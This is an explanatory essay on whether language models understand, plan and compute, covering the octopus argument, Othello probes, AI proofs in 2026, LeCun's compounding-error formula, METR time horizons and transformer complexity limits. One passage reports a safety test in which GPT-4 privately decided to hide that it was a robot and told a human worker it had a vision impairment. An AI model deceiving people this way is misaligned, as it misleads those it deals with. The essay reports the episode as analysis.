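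Identifying this fallacy doesn't rebut Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They argued that the training data lack the information a learner would need, not that prediction is too simple to amount to understanding. This is the kind of evidence that Millière and Buckner ask for. A reply has to show either that the information is there or that understanding doesn't require it.

Millière and Buckner describe replies of both kinds. One divides competence with meaning into an inferential part (defining, paraphrasing, drawing conclusions) and a referential part (connecting words to things). Text alone could plausibly teach the inferential part, because it depends on how words relate to one another. As for the referential part, some philosophers point out that people can refer to things they have never seen, because their words inherit a history of use from others. A model that learned from human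 text might inherit reference in the same way, although the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that a speaker must also intend to use a word for the same stuff as other people. A third suggestion is that training on human ratings links a model's words to the world by adding a standard from outside the text.

Sahlgren and Carlsson object to treating understanding as a single thing. Someone who hears a person with a heavy load call out "door!" may know the word, be able to point to the door, realise that the speaker wants help, or open it. Sahlgren and Carlsson concede that a text-only model can't open a door or recognise one, and that it has no intent of its own. But they argue that if understanding means recovering intent, a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables would understand more than a model with near-human reading comprehension, which seems absurd.

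### A board inside a network, and a missing law of gravity

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, tested the claim about world models directly with the board game Othello, in which each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's. They trained a small transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3", without showing it a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They then picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. On the removed games, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it had not simply memorised games.

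They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity. Its error rate was 1.7 per cent at best, compared with about 25 per cent for a transformer with random weights. To check that the transformer used this information, they changed the activity until the probe read a different disc on one square. The transformer's predictions changed to match the altered board, differing from the correct set of legal moves by an average of 0.12 squares, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

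The Othello result refutes the general claim that training on next-token prediction can't produce an internal model of whatever generated the sequence. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model's words refer to things in the world, because writing about bears doesn't determine a bear the way a list of moves fully determines an Othello board. Salvaggio could reasonably count the board as part of the network's closed world.

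Keyon Vafa and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², they trained it further on a few examples of forces and had it predict others. They then used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions, and got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. In tests with Othello, networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves.

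The orbit result supports part of what Chomsky and colleagues wrote, because the network predicted orbits well without finding the law that explains them. It probably extended each path by methods that worked only for orbits, which was all that its training objective required. The result does not support their claim that such a network cannot find the law, since with other training data, learning the law might improve its predictions. The two experiments suggest that learning to predict well sometimes, but not always, produces a model of the underlying process, and that researchers have to examine the inside of the network to find out whether it has.

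### The mathematics of 2026

Open mathematical problems are a strong test of the claim about discovery, because the training data contain no solution to repeat. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or partial results for 372 such problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63 per cent of the results were full solutions and 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases.

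Some of these solutions reused known ideas in new places. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick in two of them. It replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned that the same trick had solved two such different problems. He also mentions the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A critic who says that these solutions only stitch together old forms, and so aren't discoveries, would have to say the same of much human mathematics.

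Bender rejects this sort of comparison. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she replies that people reuse one another's phrases because they find them meaningful, and that they do so with communicative intent. This may well be a real difference between people and models, but it concerns the meaning and intent behind the reuse and gives no reason to expect models to write worse proofs.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood series, lie on one line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page brief and 17 million lines of Lean. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge held back a 250,000-page AI-written draft because he thought it inappropriate to dump "slop" on mathematicians.

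Bender, Gebru and colleagues held that machine text seems coherent because readers supply the meaning. That cannot explain why a Lean proof passes a proof checker, which only applies fixed rules. The code could still prove something other than the Riemann Hypothesis, so volunteers used two independent tools to compare its theorem with a statement that experts had already vetted (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

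Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, explains that computer scientists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. It compares two formulas for an *n* × *n* table of numbers *a*:

det(*a*) = Σ_σ sgn(σ) *a*₁,σ(1) ⋯ *a*ₙ,σ(n)

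perm(*a*) = Σ_σ *a*₁,σ(1) ⋯ *a*ₙ,σ(n)

Each sum runs over every way σ of picking one entry from each row and column. The only difference is that the determinant multiplies each term by a sign, sgn(σ), which is +1 or −1. The signs cause so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *n*. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut if the steps are additions and multiplications. This result covers every possible method of this kind, including those nobody has thought of, so a model could not have reached it by checking cases.

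In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI's success does not come mainly from counterexamples, which made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of recent human ones.

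### Whether these systems were still next-word predictors

Defenders of the original arguments can reply that the systems of 2026 differ from the ones those arguments described. Developers also trained the newer systems by reinforcement learning, often with a check for correct answers, and people or other software tested their proofs and guided the work. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and allowed that other training might teach some meaning. On that definition, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't evidence against their argument.

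This is a fair defence of Bender and Koller, but not of everyone who uses their conclusion. Chomsky and colleagues applied their "cannot" to ChatGPT itself in 2023, when it had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who dismisses a current chatbot as a next-word predictor also can't attribute its successes to its later training, because if that training explains the successes, the description left out something important.

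It remains unclear how much each ingredient contributed. A checker can reject bad steps but can't suggest good ones, so the proofs also required a network that proposed useful ideas. Reinforcement learning may have taught the network to search for such ideas, or may mainly have drawn out what it had learned from text. Settling this would require comparing the same network before and after each stage of training, with the same tools. The evidence about prediction alone comes from simpler cases, such as GPT-3's sums and the Othello network. These cases show that prediction can produce abilities and internal models that critics had ruled out, but not that it would have been enough for the Riemann hypothesis.

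### The part that no behaviour could refute

After the announcement, some critics shifted their argument from what AI can prove to what counts as a proof. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no human could claim to understand the document or be fully certain that it was correct. The Lean checks largely answer the worry about correctness, but the lack of human understanding is a more serious objection. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can learn from it and check it for themselves. That is a good reason to want a better proof, but it concerns human understanding and doesn't settle what the model can do.

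From the start, the older arguments similarly implied that a machine's success would change the assessment of the task but not of the machine. Bender and Koller considered what would follow if programs that learned from text alone translated as well as those trained on matched translations. They admitted that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that prediction without explanation, "even when successful, is pseudoscience".

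Evidence can help show whether a language model has communicative intent, depending on how we define intent. Millière and Buckner describe human intentions as fairly stable over time and consistent with a person's other goals and beliefs. In 2024 they doubted that language models had anything like this, since the same model could give bird facts in one session and insist in the next that birds are robots. But they also discuss a safety test in which GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve an image puzzle for it. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. They treat this as an anecdote and call for controlled studies. Such studies could show whether a system has stable aims that guide what it writes. If a critic says that real intent also requires consciousness or a human way of life, nothing the system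 writes could settle the question.

A claim about meaning that fits every possible output can't show that a system is safe. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber observe that if everyone believed AI systems were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how such systems could threaten human existence. But GPT-4's message misled the worker whether or not GPT-4 meant anything by it.

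## The claim that errors compound and a next-word predictor cannot plan

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input, and the model can't go back and delete one. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, used this fact to argue that small errors accumulate until long answers almost always go wrong. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) names a 2022 paper by LeCun as the most-cited version of the argument. In March 2023, LeCun put the argument on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a New York University debate. He presented the same conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

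### LeCun's formula

The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a thread in which LeCun set out the argument. He let *e* be the probability that any one token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is correct only if no token does so:

*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004 per cent of the time. LeCun wrote that training could reduce *e* but not eliminate the problem, so a solution would require models that are not autoregressive.

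The algebra is correct, but it assumes that *e* is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether training might instead pull a model's text back towards the truth.

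Whether a model can recover depends on what counts as leaving the tree. Suppose a model writes that seven times eight is 54, then corrects it to 56. If the tree contains only texts without mistakes, the model left it but still reached the right answer. If the tree contains every text that ends in the right answer, the model never left it, and *e* is the chance of a mistake that the model will never repair. That chance could be far lower than the model's overall error rate, and nobody can work it out just from knowing that the model writes one token at a time.

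### Recovery and voting

A chain with two states, on track and off track, shows how much recovery matters. At each step, a model that is on track slips with probability *e*, and a model that is off track returns with probability *r*. If πₜ is the probability of being on track after *t* steps, then

πₜ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)πₜ + *r*(1 − πₜ)

The probability of being on track settles at π = *r*/(*r* + *e*), where slips and returns balance. If the chance of a slip at each step (*e*) is 1 per cent and the chance of a return (*r*) is 20 per cent, a mistake lasts five steps on average and π is 0.20/0.21, or about 95 per cent. The probability gets close to that value within about twenty steps and stays there, however long the text.

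The 95 per cent is the chance that the model is on track when it stops, which is what matters if the answer comes at the end. In a task where every step has to be right, a later correction is useless. Voting can still help there, because it can remove an error before the next step builds on it. Suppose that software samples several answers at each step and accepts one when it is *k* votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability *p* = 1 − *e* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

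*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

For small *e*, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is about *e*ᵏ, so the chance of getting all *n* steps right is about (1 − *e*ᵏ)ⁿ. The table compares the three cases for *e* = 1 per cent.

| Steps | Every step right | On track at the end, *r* = 20% | Every step right, voting with *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 99.999% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 99.99% |
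| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 95% | 36% |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three would raise the last figure from 36 to 99 per cent. But voting only works if the samples' errors are fairly independent. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, taking more votes makes that answer more likely to win.

A proof checker such as Lean rejects a bad step however often the model proposes it. Miranda therefore suggests comparing autoregressive models with and without a checker, instead of treating the compounding-error formula as a reason to abandon them.

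### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Near the size at which they began to fail, the models also wrote less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more.

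Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test itself had caused some of the failures. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed more moves than the models had room to write, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could write a program to print the moves when Lawsen asked for one. But lack of room can't explain the earliest failures, at seven disks, which need only 127 moves.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) offer a better explanation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The models made many correct moves before their first error, which suggests that they had the right plan but made a mistake carrying it out. LeCun's formula predicts a similar collapse. A model that gets 1 per cent of moves wrong would solve the puzzle 53 per cent of the time with six disks, 8 per cent with eight, and almost never with ten. Apple's result is therefore good evidence that errors compound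 when a model must list every move without a mistake, but weak evidence that it cannot reason. The drop in the amount of reasoning is harder to explain by such mistakes, and may mean that the models stopped working on long puzzles before solving them.

### When errors breed errors

To isolate slips, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 the best model in this experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. That model had 32 billion weights and had to answer without writing any reasoning.

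Its error rate also rose as the task went on, so LeCun's formula overestimated its accuracy here. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, also appeared in models with over 200 billion weights, which were almost perfect when the record contained no errors. Next-token training may be part of the cause, since the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong totals is another wrong total.

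However, the effect disappeared in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy held up even when every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that this training rewards correct answers over likely continuations. Another is that the models' input no longer included their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn afresh.

Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could do only a few when it had to answer immediately. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, could do over 100, and GPT-5 could do 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. All these models are autoregressive, so autoregression alone can't explain the failures.

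Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Under the formula, the chance of success falls to one half at a task length of *n* ≈ 0.69/*e* steps. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it extends that length from 69 steps to 693. LeCun had allowed that training could reduce *e*, and under his assumptions each halving of *e* doubles that length.

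### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which describes a system called MAKER. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle on which the models Apple tested had failed, with 20 disks, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write long reasoning.

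MAKER relied heavily on outside structure. The researchers divided the task into single moves, and each call to the model handled only one. Every prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and software accepted a reply once it was three votes ahead of any other. The software also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. On short replies the model erred about once in a thousand moves, and in a trial on 10,000 positions, two separate runs never failed at the same position. Even so, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

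The result refutes the claim that an autoregressive model cannot be part of a reliable long process. It provides little evidence about planning, because people supplied the plan and divided the task into steps, and a few lines of ordinary code would have solved the puzzle. Dividing a task this way can also do harm. *LEAD* (2026) examines the same approach and identifies a "no-recovery bottleneck". A model that sees only the current state has no record from which to detect an earlier mistake, so a wrong move that survives the vote goes uncorrected. The method suits tasks with small, clearly defined steps, which much real work lacks.

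### How success falls on longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that these results roughly fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent is as likely to fail in one minute of a task as in any other. An agent with a half-life of *T* would then complete a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*). This has the same form as LeCun's formula, but with length measured in minutes of human work instead of tokens.

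Ord changed his mind in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull distribution to the same data. This distribution adds a parameter *k*, so the probability of success becomes 2^(−(*t*/*T*)ᵏ). When *k* is 1 the hazard is constant, and when *k* is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* to be close to 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. The value for AI hardly changed as models improved, and the progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task.

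The difference is large for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. If an agent's horizon is 10 hours, its chance of completing a 100-hour task is 0.1 per cent with a constant hazard and 6 per cent with *k* = 0.6. A person with the same horizon and *k* = 0.37 would have a 20 per cent chance. On short tasks, a constant hazard implies that the agent is 99 per cent reliable up to about nine minutes, while *k* = 0.6 implies this only up to half a minute. Ord warns that another curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 per cent horizon twenty times as long, so nobody knows how long a task AI can do with that reliability.

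A hazard can fall even if agents never recover from mistakes, because some tasks may be much harder for AI than others of the same length. METR's data support this explanation. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run independently had a 50 per cent chance of failure, all six results would agree on only about 3 per cent of tasks. Much of the failure that looks like compounding error must therefore come from particular tasks the model can't do.

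Time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

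The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra's 12-hour figure had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026), an update to the set of tasks, used measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

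METR's tasks mostly have clear goals that software can check, and models do worse on other work. In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

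This gap is roughly what we would expect from the two-state chain. A model can get back on track only if something shows that it has gone wrong, and a failed software test is a much clearer sign than a vague sense that a research idea is weak. LeCun's argument may therefore be closer to the truth where mistakes are hard to detect. But the limit would then depend on the available feedback, and it would also affect people and systems that don't write one token at a time.

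### Paths and rhymes

A model could be bad at planning even without compounding errors. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, makes this point with a simple task that a network fails to learn because of next-token training itself.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because the network has to work out which arm leads to the goal. After that, each point has only one onward connection, which the network can look up in the list.

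During training the network always sees the correct earlier part of the path. It soon learns to predict every step but the first by looking up the next connection, and then gets almost no further practice at tracing an arm from end to end. Only the first step still requires that search, and training on that step alone is too little for the network to learn it. The network therefore guesses, and with *d* arms it finds the right path about one time in *d*, even on new graphs of exactly the kind it trained on. LeCun's formula doesn't describe this failure, because the error occurs at the first step and the later steps are easy.

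Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed the explanation by changing the training. When the network had to write the path backwards from the goal, each step became a simple lookup, and the network learned the task. It also learned some versions of the task when they hid the earlier steps of the answer during training, so it had to predict the whole path at once. The architecture could therefore do the task, but training with the usual objective on answers in the usual order had taught the network a shortcut. A model that can write notes first could avoid the problem by tracing the path backwards before it answers, if it has been trained to do so.

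Looking ahead helps a network predict some kinds of text, such as rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". They found that features representing "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

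This result shows that a model can choose a later word in advance even though it outputs one word at a time. The result may differ from the star graph's because knowing the rhyme helps to predict many of the words before it, so ordinary training rewards planning in verse. But the plan covered only one line, so it doesn't show that a model can organise months of work.

### LeCun's position in late 2026

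LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI, a company that builds what he calls world models. Brown University (2026) quotes him defining a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Such a system could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while fully self-driving cars still don't exist. Another account of the talk, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), adds that he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that can't do chores a ten-year-old manages without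 training.

He had always held much of this view. The 2022 paper already proposed world models, and the 2023 debate was about whether language models need sensory grounding. In July 2026 he was still arguing that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun's claim about errors has narrowed, however. The formula made no exception for code or mathematics, and an uncorrected error is especially damaging in a long proof. LeCun could reply that the per-token error rate *e* is small when sequences are predictable, or that programs and proofs have checkers. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the outcome depend on the task and the surrounding software, not on the autoregressive design alone.

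In November 2026, 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported LeCun's newer claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He may be right, but he had said in Seoul that current language models also learn from images and video, so a limit on text-only training wouldn't settle what they can do. The lack of capable household robots is better evidence for his view, though it could also reflect poor hardware or a shortage of data about physical actions. A fair test would give a language model and a world model the same robot and similar training data, then compare them on chores in houses new to both.

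## What transformers provably cannot compute

LeCun's formula depends on an error rate, which nobody can work out from a network's design. Other theorists have proved limits on which functions a transformer can compute, whatever weights training produces. The theorems are sound, but people disagree about which systems they cover and whether a particular failure comes from the architecture or training.

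### How one symbol loses its influence

The usual test case is parity, which Minsky and Papert also used in 1969. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, so changing any one bit changes the answer. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that a transformer has trouble with tasks this sensitive to single bits, because each bit's effect on its output shrinks as the string grows.

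The reason is that attention averages over positions. If a head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) gives every position the same weight, and *k* of the *n* bits are ones, it outputs *k*/*n*. Changing one bit moves this value by 1/*n*, which is 0.1 for a ten-bit string but only 0.001 for a thousand-bit string. A head can favour some positions, but if all its scores lie between −*A* and *A*, no position can receive a weight above *e*²ᴬ/(*n* − 1), which also shrinks as *n* grows. The later parts of the network are smooth functions, which can magnify a small difference only by a fixed factor. Hahn followed the difference through every layer and showed that changing any one symbol except the last changes the final output by at most a constant divided by *n*.

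Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, yet on long inputs the network must give them almost the same probabilities. Even if it answers correctly every time, its confidence falls towards 50 per cent as the inputs get longer.

Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score: no fixed network of this kind can compute parity on strings of every length. The proof fixes a small share of the bits at values that draw the heads' attention away from almost all the others. After this step is repeated for each layer, the output depends on at most *c* of the unfixed bits, where *c* does not grow with *n*. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so the network must get some strings wrong.

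Real language models use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions. Hahn noted that an equally strong result for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, and warned that the existing results apply only to sufficiently long inputs. For example, the limit on attention weights does not restrict them on inputs shorter than *e*²ᴬ positions, which is about 22,000 if *A* is 5.

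### A transformer that computes parity

Low confidence is not the same as a wrong answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, chose weights by hand for a two-layer transformer with soft attention that gets parity right at every length. It works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, attention averages the bits, so every position receives *k*/*n*.
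2. Each position *i* compares this value with its own position number, stored as *i*/*n*. Only the position where *i* = *k* sets a flag.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd-numbered positions and another to even-numbered ones. The difference between their results is positive if the flag is at an odd position, which means that *k* is odd, and negative otherwise.

The network made no mistakes in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence was very low, as Hahn's result requires. On a string of 999 bits, its output probability differed from one half by less than one millionth.

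Chiang and Cholak found a way around this too, using layer normalisation, a transformer component that rescales each vector to a standard size and can therefore turn a tiny positive number into a large one. Hahn's proof does not cover this rescaling because it isn't smooth near zero. In practice, though, software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the function smooth again, so Hahn's limit applies again.

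When Chiang and Cholak trained networks of the same shape, none learned parity under any of the many settings they tried. To see why, they varied the one weight in their exact solution that computes *k*/*n*. The loss rose and fell so rapidly that small adjustments would be unlikely to lead back to the right value. Like Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that the practical obstacle to parity is learning.

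### The TC0 bound

A more general approach compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each input length *n* has its own circuit, and theorists ask how size and depth must grow with *n*. The table lists the main classes of problems, each of which contains the one above it.

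| Class | What can solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same circuits with gates that can also take majority votes | Parity |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose gates take two inputs and whose depth grows as log *n* | Tracking shuffles of five cups |
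| L | A computer whose working memory grows as log *n* | Deciding whether a path joins two points in a network |
| P | A computer whose running time grows as a power of *n* | Deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string |

Parity is in TC0 because voting gates can check whether at least one bit is a one, at least two are, and so on up to *n*. Adding the results for odd thresholds and subtracting those for even ones gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can't compute parity, so AC0 is smaller than TC0. For the other steps in the table, no one has proved that the larger class contains anything new. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it was not even known whether TC0 equals P.

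Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass of a transformer can only solve problems in TC0. They assumed a fixed number of layers and, for an input of length *n*, about log *n* bits of precision, enough to point to any position in the input. The usual way to prove such a result is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and join the circuits together. Averaging over all positions requires counting, which the voting gates in TC0 circuits can do. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has fixed depth, as TC0 requires.

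Tracking five cups as they are shuffled is an example of a task this bound would rule out. Given a list of *n* shuffles, the task is to say whether every cup ends up where it started. Counting how often each shuffle occurs isn't enough, because the order matters. This problem is among the hardest in NC1, so if a single pass could solve it at every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but no one has proved it, so the impossibility result depends on that conjecture.

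Two other limits don't depend on such a conjecture. Real networks usually store each number in 16 or 32 bits, however long the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a theorem that transformers with fixed precision can compute only functions in AC0, so they can't compute parity on long enough strings. Chiang and Cholak's construction can compute parity only because its numbers become more precise as the string grows.

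The other limit concerns the permanent, the function at the centre of the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof that the permanent lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC0. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports later work that places transformers within this stricter version. No single forward pass could therefore compute the permanent of every table, although a language model can still help to prove a theorem about the permanent.

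Width can matter as well as depth. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent proof that shallow text-generating transformers can't compose functions (look up an answer in one table, then use it to look up another in a second table) unless their width grows as a power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal traced the TC0 limit to transformers' parallel processing of all positions, which also makes them practical to train at scale. Recurrent networks keep a running state, so they can compute parity by flipping it whenever they read a one. The researchers speculated that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits, and called this "a potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". But they noted that their proof does not cover a model that uses its own previous output as input, as every chatbot does.

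### What written steps add

A model that writes intermediate steps can solve parity with a running total. For example, after each bit of the string 10110010, the model writes 1 if it has seen an odd number of ones so far and 0 if it has seen an even number.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

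The last total is 0, so the number of ones is even. Each forward pass needs only the previous total and the next bit, so the written total serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's state. If the third bit were 0 instead of 1, every total from the third onwards would change, including the answer.

The same method works for every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading from left to right. The model writes the machine's current state after each symbol. Parity needs two states, and the five cups need 120, one for each possible arrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that steps proportional to *n* are enough for all regular languages, while steps proportional to log *n* add little.

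*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey by Lena Strobl and colleagues, reports that a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if its number of steps grows as a power of *n*. The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes a record of each step the machine takes. It has nowhere to store the tape itself, so it works out the tape's contents from this record, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain. It adds up the head's past moves to find where the head is now. Then it uses attention to find the most recent step at which the head was in the same place, and reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

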